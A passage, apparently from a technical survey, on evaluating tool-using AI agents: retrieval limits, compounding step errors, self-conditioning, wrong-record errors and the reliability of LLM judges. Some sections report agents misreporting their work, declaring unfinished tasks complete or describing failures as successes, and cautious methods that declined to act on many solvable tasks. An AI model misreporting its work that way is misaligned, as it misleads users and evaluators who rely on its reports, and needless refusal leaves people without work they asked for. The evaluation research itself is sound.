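The gains mostly disappeared when GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. It completed about 55% of requests when shown five of the 128 tools, compared with about 58% with the full catalogue, and matched the full catalogue only when the list grew to 30 tools. Across all three sizes of the retail and telecom environment, TRACER did worse than the full catalogue at 8 of the 12 list lengths tested. The 30-tool list still saved money by cutting the input at each step by 61%.

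One reason is that an early mistake takes the agent into a sequence of calls that no past run contains. The share of steps outside the recorded sequences rose from 13% to 37%, and on those steps the program falls back on the description search that did badly in the table. Some of the gain in selection may also have had little practical value. Without TRACER, GPT-5.4 often called `get_order_details` when the recorded answer was a more specific tool. That counts as an error, but the agent can usually still do the right thing after an unnecessary lookup.

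GPT-5.4-mini benefited much more. With the 128-tool catalogue, its success rate rose by 14 to 15 points at every list length, so a short list seems to help most when the model has trouble choosing tools without one. Most of the requests in that environment are synthetic, though, and may be easier to predict from past sequences than real customers' requests.

### When retrieval is the bottleneck

Retrieval limits task completion when the agent isn't shown a tool it needs and can neither find it nor finish the task without it. This is most likely when a program searches once, using only the wording of the request. In ComplexMCP, Gemini 3 Flash lost three quarters of its successes when it was limited to a fixed list of 30 tools chosen this way. The same problem can also occur when the agent searches repeatedly but the search program matches tool descriptions poorly.

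When the search program is reliable and the agent can search repeatedly, finishing a task depends more on choosing the right tools and recovering from errors than on retrieval. GPT-5.4 failed almost half of the standard PlanBench-XL tasks, even though the search program listed every working tool that matched. Better retrieval scores would not have prevented most of those failures.

A developer can estimate how much retrieval lowers an agent's pass rate by running the same tasks with retrieved tools, with hand-picked tools and, if it fits, with the full catalogue. In ToolRet's single-service test, hand-picked tools raised GPT-3.5's pass rate by 11 points over the untrained search, but 38% of attempts still failed. Without such a comparison, a low completeness score is good evidence that the agent will struggle, unless the catalogue has many substitutes, but success is hard to predict from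 a high score.

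## Why can accuracy at single steps mislead about long tasks?

A retrieval score evaluates the list of tools an agent gets, while step-level metrics evaluate each decision the agent makes with that list. They measure whether the agent picks the recorded tool, fills in the recorded arguments or writes a call that runs. Researchers often report the average over all steps of all tasks. An agent with an average of 95% could fail most 20-step tasks or complete nine in ten of them.

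### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent gets every step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened earlier, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and all $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 95% accuracy per step, the agent completes 77% (0.95⁵) of five-step tasks, such as the lamp task, and 36% (0.95²⁰) of 20-step tasks.

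Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

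An improvement in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to detect in a test with a few hundred questions, but it allows an agent to complete tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues measured differences of this kind. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then found the longest list of words whose numbers each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though all three models now have successors. If the formula held exactly, their accuracies per step would be 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. In 1,000 separate additions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none.

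In practice, success does fall steeply as tasks get longer. *LUMINA* (2026) reports this for two Qwen3 models in three simulated worlds, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 27 papers on agent failures. But the formula predicts a steep fall even for an agent whose accuracy never changes, so the fall alone doesn't show that agents become less accurate as they go along. It doesn't show that the formula is right either, and real agents violate all of its assumptions, sometimes in ways that help them succeed.

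### One average, different agents

Imagine 100 tasks of 20 steps each. An agent with 95% accuracy makes 100 mistakes in the 2,000 steps, and its success rate depends on where they fall:

| Where the 100 mistakes fall | Tasks without a mistake |
|---|---|
| one in every task | 0% |
| scattered at random | 36% |
| ten in each of ten tasks | 90% |

An agent of the last kind might handle ordinary returns perfectly and be hopeless with gift cards.

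Results in *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) suggest that real mistakes often cluster. The benchmark has 1,228 working tools from RapidAPI, the marketplace behind ToolBench, and 5,670 queries by the paper's count, although its breakdown by domain adds up to 5,870. A query typically needs three to ten or more tools. Two of the metrics compare the names of the tools a model calls with those in the reference trajectory. Exact match is the share of queries for which the model called exactly the right tools, and inclusion is the average share of the right tools that it called.

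On plainly worded queries, Claude 4 scored 85.5% on inclusion and 84.6% on exact match. If it had missed tools independently, its exact match would have been 0.855³, or 63%, on three-tool queries and lower on longer ones. So nearly all the missing tools came from about 15% of the queries, where the model named almost none of the right tools. This looks more like misreading whole requests, or replying in the wrong format, than making mistakes at single steps.

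Two models can also have similar average inclusion but different rates of exact match. On the indirectly worded versions of the queries, Claude 4 and Kimi K2 scored 66.8% and 66.6% on inclusion, but 44.5% and 32.1% on exact match. Some of that gap may come from unnecessary calls, which lower exact match but don't change inclusion.

### Errors that the agent can repair

The formula assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. In the lamp task, however, an agent that types `O-5531` instead of `O-5513` gets an error from `get_order`, checks the number and tries again. If the agent corrects half of its mistakes, only 2.5% of its steps leave a mistake uncorrected, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 0.975²⁰, or 60%.

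Some agents repair far more than half. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replayed agents' runs call by call and looked for the first call that could not run, for example because it had an argument of the wrong type or referred to a missing record. One GPT-5.4 agent, which followed a plan that it had written beforehand, succeeded on 94% of 200 BFCL V3 conversations. Only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. The success rate is a weighted average of the two kinds of run:

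$$P(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r$$

Here $q$ is the share of clean runs, those with no invalid call, $s$ is their success rate, and $r$ is the success rate of the other runs. Even if every clean run succeeded, at least (0.94 − 0.47)/0.53, or 89%, of the runs with an invalid call must also have succeeded. A developer who assumed that any invalid call makes a run fail would have expected a success rate of at most 47%.

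Invalid calls are probably the easiest mistakes to repair, because the environment usually reports them. But an agent that cancels the wrong item, such as the kettle instead of the lamp, gets a success message. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, counted such cases in AgentCE-Bench, where agents look up values to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished. In 393 of those, the grid still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set.

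Other mistakes are obvious but can't be undone, such as refunding 125.00 instead of 40.00 when the shop has no tool for taking money back. The share of errors that an agent can repair therefore depends on the tools as well as the model, so a step-level score from one environment is weak evidence of that share in another.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's accuracy can also change during a task. To measure this without testing planning or knowledge, Sinha and colleagues reused their dictionary but gave the model one word per turn and asked for the running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new word's number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

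In a test where models worked without writing out any reasoning first, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer, or because the models' own wrong answers made further wrong answers more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered even the large models' accuracy, and more errors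 lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another one.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

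Adding numbers is much simpler than serving a customer, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from other benchmarks. They estimate that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are rough judgements about runs in which an agent kept repeating a mistake. Nobody reran them with the mistakes corrected in the agent's history, so some of the agents might have failed anyway.

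Later work broadly confirms that errors are not independent. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify wrong final answers in multi-turn conversations, and traced roughly 70% to 90% of them to earlier responses. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in the conversation cut the performance of strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning may not always prevent the problem, although the combined figures don't show how much that model lost. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail.

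If wrong answers in the history do harm, a developer might want to clean them up. Pakhomov and colleagues tested such edits on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped 319 AgentCE-Bench runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, changed the history in one of several ways, and let one of the two models continue. The wrong value stayed in the grid each time. They then counted how many of the next squares, up to three, held the right value at the end.

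| Change to the history | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| none, apart from filler text | 50% |
| the wrong call rewritten as a correct one | 44% |
| a note with no useful content | 51% |
| a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |

In the shop example, the second row would be a history showing that the agent had cancelled the lamp, when the database showed that it had cancelled the kettle. A model that trusted the history would have no reason to fix the order. These newer models seem to do worse when a mistake remains in the records but is hidden from view than when it is visible, although the two edits also differ in who appears to be speaking and where the correct value appears.

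### Scoring from a corrected history

Many step-level tests correct the history and the records before each decision, as in the static version of the lamp task. They therefore measure $p$ under the best possible conditions, where self-conditioning cannot lower it.

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested models on conversations in which they had to remember which period of time the questions were about. With a correct history, the models' accuracy on the last question was 3 to 11 points higher than their average over all turns. When the same models had to build on their own earlier answers, their accuracy on the last question fell quickly as conversations got longer. A developer who looked only at the scores with a correct history would expect longer conversations to go well.

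Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for customer support with tools in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*. They fine-tuned four small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) on example conversations. When the models continued from a correct history, the average share of turns that a language model judged successful rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. They then tested each model on 77 workflows that required tools, with the model continuing from its own messages and calls. Before fine-tuning, no model completed any workflow. Afterwards, the best model completed eight, another completed three, and the other two completed none.

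The contrast is striking, but the corrected history may not be the main reason for it. Most of the turns needed only a written reply, and the models had improved mainly at those. Even with a correct history, the best model matched the recorded tool call exactly just 18% of the time. The workflows needed about two calls each, so the simple formula predicts a completion rate of 0.18², or 3%. The model actually completed 10%, perhaps because it could retry a rejected call twice. The average over turns was misleading mostly because it mixed easy replies with hard calls. (The test also rejected any call that differed from the recorded one, so it may have failed some workflows that would have worked.)

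PlanBench-XL showed a similar gap, since Qwen3-8B did well on its one-step tasks and solved none of the full ones.

### Unequal steps and other routes

Average step accuracy gives every step the same weight, even though some errors matter more to customers than others. Suppose two agents each score 80% by getting four of the five lamp steps right. One calls `list_orders` with a misspelt customer number, gets an error and corrects it. The other makes no mistakes until the last step, where it refunds the whole order. A benchmark could give more weight to calls that write data than to calls that read it, but that wouldn't always work, because a wrong lookup is harmless if it returns an error but can ruin the task if it returns another customer's order.

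Steps can also look wrong when they aren't. An agent might refund the lamp before cancelling it. If the shop allows the calls in either order, the final records would be the same, but a step-by-step comparison with the reference would mark both calls wrong and give the agent 60%.

He and colleagues checked which tools were called and also had a language model compare each final answer with a reference answer. On the indirectly worded queries, GPT-5 mini called exactly the right tools 15.5% of the time, but 38.0% of its answers were judged correct. So at least 22.5% of its answers were judged correct even though it hadn't called exactly the right tools. Some of these runs must have included an extra call or used a different tool that did the same job. In others, the model may have answered from memory, or the judging model may have accepted a wrong answer.

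Rezaeian and colleagues check only whether a call can run, not whether it matches a reference, so they avoid penalizing other routes. Their method accepts the refund-first solution, but it also accepts the call that cancels the kettle, which also runs.

### The right tool on the wrong record

Suppose the customer has two open orders with a lamp in each, and writes "please cancel the lamp I ordered yesterday". The agent calls `cancel_item` with a valid order number and item number, but they are from last week's order. Metrics that check tool choice or argument validity would both count this call as correct.

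*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses 60 office tasks designed to isolate this mistake. Each involves finding the right person, document, meeting, customer account or support ticket among similar ones. The paper tests five models with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four methods required the model to act, and two allowed it to ask a question or decline to act.

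No run used the wrong tool, but the models acted on the wrong record in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs with the four methods that required action. Showing the models fewer tools, or a list of candidate records, made little or no difference.

The errors came from a few kinds of task. Models that acted directly chose the wrong record every time the right one depended on dates, and in 20% of runs when two people had similar names or one project name appeared in several systems. They never chose wrongly among similar document versions, related customer accounts or near-duplicate records. The percentages imply that eight tasks depended on dates and that five were truly ambiguous, with no way to know which record the user meant. Those 13 tasks account for 65 of the 78 errors in the 300 direct runs.

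The models were certain to fail the five ambiguous tasks, because they had to act and every action counted as wrong. Without those tasks, the error rate would have been 53 out of 275, or 19%. This shows that agents can select the right tool every time and still fail about one task in five. It isn't an estimate of how often agents make this mistake at work, because Suresh Babu and Indukuri chose tasks that were likely to cause confusion.

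The two cautious methods never chose a wrong tool or record, but they completed only 31.7% and 26.0% of the tasks, compared with about 74% for the others. They must therefore have refrained from acting in all their remaining runs, including well over half of those in which the right record could be found. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they count a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible record from the start. This leaves out needless questions about tasks that began with several plausible records, such as asking which order a user means when the user has already given its date.

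### What a success score leaves out

Looking only at the outcome doesn't reveal why a task failed or whether a success involved a lucky guess. He et al. designed TRAJECT-Bench for this reason, adding three metrics to exact match and inclusion. Usage measures whether the model gave its tools the recorded arguments. Trajectory satisfaction is a language model's rating of how fully the calls would meet the request, used when no reference exists. Answer accuracy compares the model's final answer with the correct one.

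Together, these metrics can narrow down the cause of a failure. When He and colleagues reworded the queries to be less direct, Claude 4's exact match fell from 84.6% to 44.5%, but its usage score fell only from 83.9% to 79.4%. The model still filled in arguments fairly well, so it mainly had trouble working out which tools an indirect request required. A developer who saw only the drop in correct answers, from 90.5% to 51.7%, couldn't have told whether the model was choosing the wrong tools or filling in their arguments badly.

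Exact match also fell as the reference trajectory used more tools, and He et al. found the steepest drop between three and five. Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 held up relatively well on longer trajectories, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 did very badly beyond seven tools. Since the formula predicts falling scores for any model that makes mistakes, the differences between models are more informative than the fall itself.

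In the original tests, models mostly predicted all their calls at once. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) instead ran GPT-5.5 on the indirectly worded queries as an agent that had to search for tools and could react to errors. The agent found 75.2% of the needed tools, called 68.0% of them, and made 66.0% of the recorded calls correctly. Most of the loss therefore came from the search, less from choosing among the tools found, and very little from filling in arguments, so the search is the first thing to improve. A developer couldn't work out the success rate, which was 68.1%, from these figures, because many different mixtures of complete and incomplete tasks could average 66.0%.

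Successful runs can also differ in how much trouble they cause. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, tested 24 models on 58 tasks for a Chinese ride-hailing service with 26 tools. For each task, people played the agent's part, and the median numbers of calls and messages they needed became the reference. A failed run scores zero. A successful run scores

$$U = 0.884^{c} \times 0.783^{m}$$

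where $c$ is the number of calls beyond the reference and $m$ the number of extra messages to the customer. Han and colleagues fitted the two weights to people's choices between pairs of successful runs. One extra message costs about as much as two extra calls.

In one successful run, the customer wanted a ride to a McDonald's. The agent searched five times for wrong places before using the destination it already had, then repeated some bookings. The 18 extra calls left the run with a score of only 0.11. In another, a customer who wanted an airport pickup told the agent twice to handle the details, but it still asked for the same address three times. Only 10.3% of the 496 successful runs that Han and colleagues used in their comparisons had no extra calls or messages. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on efficiency, although that ranking used only 14 of the tasks.

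Extra messages are a better sign of waste than extra calls. When two runs differed only in their number of calls, people were evenly split, preferring the shorter run 11 times and the longer one 11 times. An agent that compares travel times from several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, and may serve the customer better. In the lamp shop, an agent that rereads the order after the cancellation makes six calls instead of five, and the sixth call would show if the kettle had been cancelled.

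Reducing invalid calls can be useful even when it doesn't raise the success rate. Rezaeian and colleagues had a language model check the GPT-5.4 agent's plan before the agent acted on it. The share of runs without an invalid call rose from 47% to 94%, but the success rate didn't improve. The check could still be well worth having in a business where each failed call costs money or alerts a member of staff. The researchers also record the position of the first invalid call, so a developer can see whether runs usually break at the second step or the tenth.

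Step-level metrics are therefore most useful once a developer knows how many whole tasks an agent completes, because they then help the developer explain the failures and choose what to fix. This is a reason to report both measures, as SLATE does. To predict completion from step-level metrics, a developer would also need to know how errors cluster, which ones the agent can repair and how it behaves after a mistake, which requires running whole tasks.

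## Can a language model judge whether a task was done?

Running whole tasks is useful only if we can tell which ones succeeded. In the lamp shop, a program can compare the final records with the correct ones. Large suites often had no correct records to compare against, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that reads an agent's work and decides whether the task was done.

Fixed answer keys are hard to use for many of these tasks, partly because live services change. Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, ask agents for the titles and links of the five most recently opened issues in a busy software project. An answer key for that task would probably be wrong within a day. Many requests also have several valid solutions, as Qin and colleagues pointed out for ToolBench. Answer keys also take time to prepare. Yin and colleagues needed about 120 hours of expert work to correct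 the solution plans for their 101 tasks. At that rate, ToolBench's 1,100 test queries would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work for one person.

### ToolEval and what replaced it

Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT grade agents' solutions on ToolBench through a program called ToolEval, which produces two scores. The pass rate is the share of queries that an agent completes within a limited budget. For the win rate, ChatGPT picks the better of two solutions to the same query. ToolEval agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of preferences.

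Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, explain how the pass rate worked. The judge decided whether the query was solvable at all and whether the agent's answer solved it, and fixed rules combined the two verdicts:

| Is the query solvable? | Does the answer solve it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pass |
| yes | no | fail |
| yes | unsure | random |
| unsure | yes | pass |
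| unsure | no or unsure | random |
| no | any verdict | pass |

The last row means that an agent can pass without solving anything. Leaving out the unsure cases, *EcoAct* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\text{Pass rate} = \frac{\text{unsolvable} + \text{solved}}{\text{unsolvable} + \text{solved} + \text{unsolved}}$$

Suppose the judge calls 40 of 100 queries unsolvable, and the agent solves 15 of the other 60. Its pass rate is 55%, although it solved only a quarter of those 60.

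This happened in practice. In February 2024, Guo, Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on one group of ToolBench queries, three times with each of two methods. With the first method, the agent followed a single path. With the second, it used ToolBench's method of going back to try another. These are the averages, with counts out of 200 queries:

| | Single path | Going back |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the judge called unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
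| Answers the judge called solved | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |

Both methods faced the same queries, so the number of unsolvable ones should have been the same. But the judge labelled twice as many unsolvable for the second method. Those extra queries passed automatically, which accounts for about 15 of the 17 points between the pass rates. The number of solved answers was nearly the same for both methods, and it was low partly because many of the services were no longer available. Only 44.4% of test calls to ToolBench's APIs still succeeded.

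Guo, Cheng and colleagues replaced most of this system. Three language models voted once on which queries were solvable, which left a fixed set of 765. GPT-4 Turbo became the judge, and stored or simulated responses replaced services that no longer worked. On the same group of queries, GPT-3.5 now scored 52.2% with a single path and 60.3% when it could go back. Across all six groups, the scores were 46.6% and 63.0%. So going back helped, but on the first group the gain was only about half of what the old scores suggested.

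When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same runs three times, its scores usually varied by only a point or two. This consistency doesn't show that the scores were right, since a judge that passed every answer would never vary. *AnyTool* (2024) provides better evidence by comparing judges with people on a group of ToolBench queries. GPT-4 agreed with people 96.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 73.9%, well below the 87.1% that Qin and colleagues had measured for ChatGPT on other samples. *AnyTool* also removed unsolvable queries by hand.

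These judges are now obsolete, but researchers still use the pass rate. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) takes a majority vote of five GPT-4o graders, which are given the query, the tools' outputs and the final response. Voting removes some random variation, but it doesn't help when all five graders make the same mistake. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) adds a small judge that is trained on larger models' verdicts and is given only the request and the answer. It was right on 88.3% of 77 sampled answers that two people had labelled.

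### What the judge gets to see

A judge's accuracy depends on the evidence it is given as well as on the model. For example, the agent in the lamp shop might cancel the kettle by mistake, refund 40.00 to the right card and tell the customer, "I've cancelled your lamp and refunded 40.00."

| Evidence | What it contains | Can the judge catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| the final message | a cancelled lamp and a refund of 40.00 | no |
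| the message and a list of required facts | both required facts appear in the message | no |
| the trajectory | a call that cancels `I-2`, which an earlier result lists as the kettle | yes, if it compares the two |
| the final records | a cancelled kettle and an open lamp | yes, easily |

A list of required facts helps a judge notice that something is missing, but the judge can't use it to detect a false statement about the records. If the customer had only asked what the lamp cost, though, the judge would only have to check the agent's answer against the correct price.

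### Five judges and their agreement with people

Several recent benchmarks run agents on real MCP servers and have a judge grade the results. *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets 104 tasks, many of which ask for long research reports. The judge sees the report, a summary of the agent's run and a more detailed version of the task that the agent never saw. It gives marks for completing the task, using tools and planning. It grades each run five times with the criteria shuffled, and the benchmark averages the marks to reduce the effect of the criteria's order.

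*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks and a catalogue of 527 tools. People wrote a list of key points for each task, and a language-model judge checks the agent's trajectory and final response for them. The judge isn't given any files or records the agent left behind.

The other benchmarks give the judge something closer to an answer key. In *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues), the judge compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. For time-sensitive questions, the reference was correct when annotators wrote it, so an answer that is correct a year later could fail. *LiveMCP-101* avoids this problem by running a second agent, which follows a plan that people have checked, at the same time as the agent under test. Both agents should therefore see the same data, such as the same five software issues.

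MCP-Atlas divides the correct answer into factual claims. The judge gives the agent's answer 1 for each claim it fulfils, 0.5 for each it partly fulfils and 0 for the rest. The average of these scores is the answer's coverage. All tasks in MCP-Atlas only read data, so a correct run leaves no changed records to inspect.

| Benchmark | Judge | Agreement with people | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
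| MCP-Bench | o4-mini | 1.43 out of 2 | 50 tasks |
| LiveMCPBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 190 runs by two Claude models |
| MCP-AgentBench | o3-mini | 92% | 60 answers by one Claude model |
| LiveMCP-101 | GPT-4.1 | kappa above 0.85 for results and 0.78 for trajectories | 30 tasks, six models |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 100 tasks |

The percentages in the third column aren't comparable across judges, because each check measured something different. For MCP-Atlas, people rated single claims as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or not fulfilled. Three options leave more room for disagreement than pass or fail, so 78% on MCP-Atlas may be a better result than 79% on LiveMCPBench.

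Percentages can also make a judge look good when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

MCP-AgentBench's judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 55 of 60 answers, with a kappa of 0.734. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) was about 0.69, which suggests that roughly four fifths of the answers got one verdict (pass or fail) and the rest got the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all 60 answers but passed only about half of the whole benchmark, so the sample may not have been typical. The three experts were unanimous on 86.7% of the answers.

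LiveMCP-101 uses a weighted kappa to measure agreement between its judge and experts. The judge marks results from 1 to 5, and a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. But a task counts as a success only if it gets a 5, so a judge that often gave 5 where an expert gave 4 could have a high kappa and still overstate the success rate. GPT-5 did best, with a success rate of 58.4% and an average mark equivalent to 73.0%.

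MCP-Bench's check of its judge is the weakest of the five. Annotators rated their agreement with the judge's marks as 0, 1 or 2, and seeing those marks first may have made them more likely to agree than if they had graded the runs themselves. The 50 tasks in this check used only a web-search server and a time server, while GPT-5 averaged 79 tool calls on the benchmark itself. The judge's instructions also conflict, because they say to ignore verbosity but not to count a step as perfect if the output is too wordy. They also say that most runs should score between 4 and 6 out of 10, so GPT-5's mark of 0.677 for fulfilling tasks doesn't mean that it completed 68% of them.

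MCP-Atlas can pass a partly wrong answer, because it requires a coverage of only 0.75. If the lamp customer asked what each of her three items had cost and which card she had used, an agent could give the right prices but the wrong card and still pass. Bandi and colleagues report pass rates of 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, 54.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.5% for GPT-5, all since superseded. The ranking stayed the same when they moved the threshold to 0.65 or 0.85, so the choice of threshold affects the scores more than the ranking.

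### What judging errors do to a score

An agreement rate combines two kinds of mistake that affect scores in opposite ways: rejecting a success and accepting a failure. If an agent's true success rate is $s$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures, the reported rate is

$$R = as + b(1-s)$$

Take an invented judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and two agents with true success rates of 30% and 50%:

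| True rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 × 30 = 27 points | 0.2 × 70 = 14 points | 41% |
| 50% | 0.9 × 50 = 45 points | 0.2 × 50 = 10 points | 55% |

The judge overstates both agents' success rates, and it overstates the weaker agent's by more because that agent has more failures for the judge to accept. The measured difference between the agents is the true difference multiplied by $a - b$, here 0.7, so it shrinks from 20 points to 14. A benchmark would need about twice as many tasks (1/0.7²) to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence. Yet this judge would agree with people on 83% of the first agent's runs and 85% of the second's, a higher rate than LiveMCPBench's judge achieves.

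The agents stay in the same order only if the judge has the same error rates for each of them. Suppose one agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and admits its failures, so the judge accepts 10% of those failures. Another succeeds on 40% but describes its failures as successes, and the judge accepts 30% of them. With $a$ still at 90%, the first agent scores 50% and the second 54%.

A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could recover the true rate by solving the equation for $s$. Mo and colleagues don't list the two rates, but they report the judge's success rates, its agreement with people and its F1 scores (a measure that combines both kinds of error). These are enough to work out the counts for the two Claude models:

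| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 116 | 14 |
| People: failure | 26 | 34 |

The judge accepted 89% of the successes, almost the same as in the invented example, but also 43% of the failures. People gave Claude Sonnet 4 a success rate of 70.5%, while the judge gave it 78.9%. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 66.3% and 70.5%. The judge therefore doubled the gap between the two agents from 4.2 to 8.4 points instead of shrinking it, although on 95 tasks a gap of either size could easily be due to chance.

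The judge can't have accepted 43% of every agent's failures, because then even an agent that never succeeded would have scored 43%, and Qwen3-32B scored 30.5%. It evidently accepted a smaller share of Qwen3-32B's failures, perhaps because a weak agent's failures are easier to recognize. A correction based on the Claude runs would therefore be wrong for other models.

Changing the judge had a similar effect. When Qwen2.5-72B graded the same runs, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 78.9% to 77.9%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 38.9% to 27.4%, widening the gap between them from 40 points to about 50. The ranking of the twelve models stayed nearly the same. This supports using a judge to distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but the success rates depend too much on the choice of judge to be quoted as facts about the agents.

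### Believing that the work is finished

Mo and colleagues classified the judge's 40 disagreements with people on the Claude runs and labelled 45% of them, about 18, hallucinated completion. In these cases, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished or acted as if it had information that it didn't have, and the judge made the same mistake. These cases probably account for most of the 26 failures that the judge accepted.

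In one such run, the agent had to find information and save it to a file. It created the file without finding the right information, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. The trajectory contained evidence of the failure, but it was long, and the judge missed it. Invented tool calls or results were a smaller problem. They caused 11 errors, and the judge caught eight of them.

A judge that sees only the final message is even easier to mislead. More than a third of the AgentCE-Bench runs that agents declared finished still contained a wrong value, and a judge that relied on those declarations would have passed all of these runs.

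A stronger agent isn't necessarily a better judge. Claude Opus 4 was the second-best agent on LiveMCPBench, but as a judge it agreed with people only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with about 75% for the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini. Mo and colleagues suspect that some models have trouble with long trajectories. On Claude Sonnet 4's runs, a vote among ten models agreed with people 77.9% of the time, less often than DeepSeek-V3 alone, at 81.1%. A vote is still a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't know which judge is good, since the worst of the ten agreed with people only 58.9% of the time.

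### Programs make different mistakes

All five benchmarks compare their language-model judges with people, who can also miss things in a long trajectory. A stricter test would have a judge and a program grade the same runs, and use the final records to settle disagreements. None of the five reports such a test, and the closest evidence comes from comparing a program with people.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches each run for the tool calls and returned values that a correct solution needs, and ignores the final message. Annotators reviewed 750 results from one model and agreed with the program on 74%. This is lower than the agreement rate for any of the judges, but the program erred mostly by rejecting runs that the annotators accepted. When it passed a run, people agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 82% (116 of 142) for LiveMCPBench's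 judge.

Wrongly passed runs can therefore make up at most about 5 of the 26 points of disagreement, so most of the rest must be runs that the program marked as failures but people would have passed. Some of these probably took a valid route that the benchmark hadn't recorded, because its stored tool results cover only calls similar to those in the reference run. The program's success rates are probably too low, while LiveMCPBench's were too high for both Claude models. A business that wants to know whether a reported success is real should find the program more useful, though a researcher who wants to credit every valid solution might prefer the judge.

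The same review found that only 79% of the reference answers were fully correct, so grading final answers against them would have unfairly penalized agents on about one task in five. Even a judge that followed the reference answers perfectly would repeat their errors. Language models produced these answers, and the error rate may be lower where experts check each reference, as they did for LiveMCP-101's plans.

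### Where a judge works well

Some tasks have no final state to compare. In one MCP-Bench task, the agent must explain why patients with a certain kind of melanoma become resistant to treatment, and find the most influential recent papers, the trials now recruiting and the known mechanisms. Two excellent reports could choose different papers and have almost no sentences in common. A program could check that each trial number exists, but not whether the explanation makes sense or answers the question. The alternative to a language model here is an expert, who would need much of an hour to judge each report.

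Precise criteria make such judging more dependable. In MCP-Bench's check, adding explicit scoring criteria raised the annotators' agreement with the judge from 1.09 to 1.43 out of 2. Shuffling the criteria and averaging the marks also helped, as agreement was 1.24 without these two steps. Agreement also varied with the judge model, from 0.95 for GPT-4o mini to 1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4, both using the full method.

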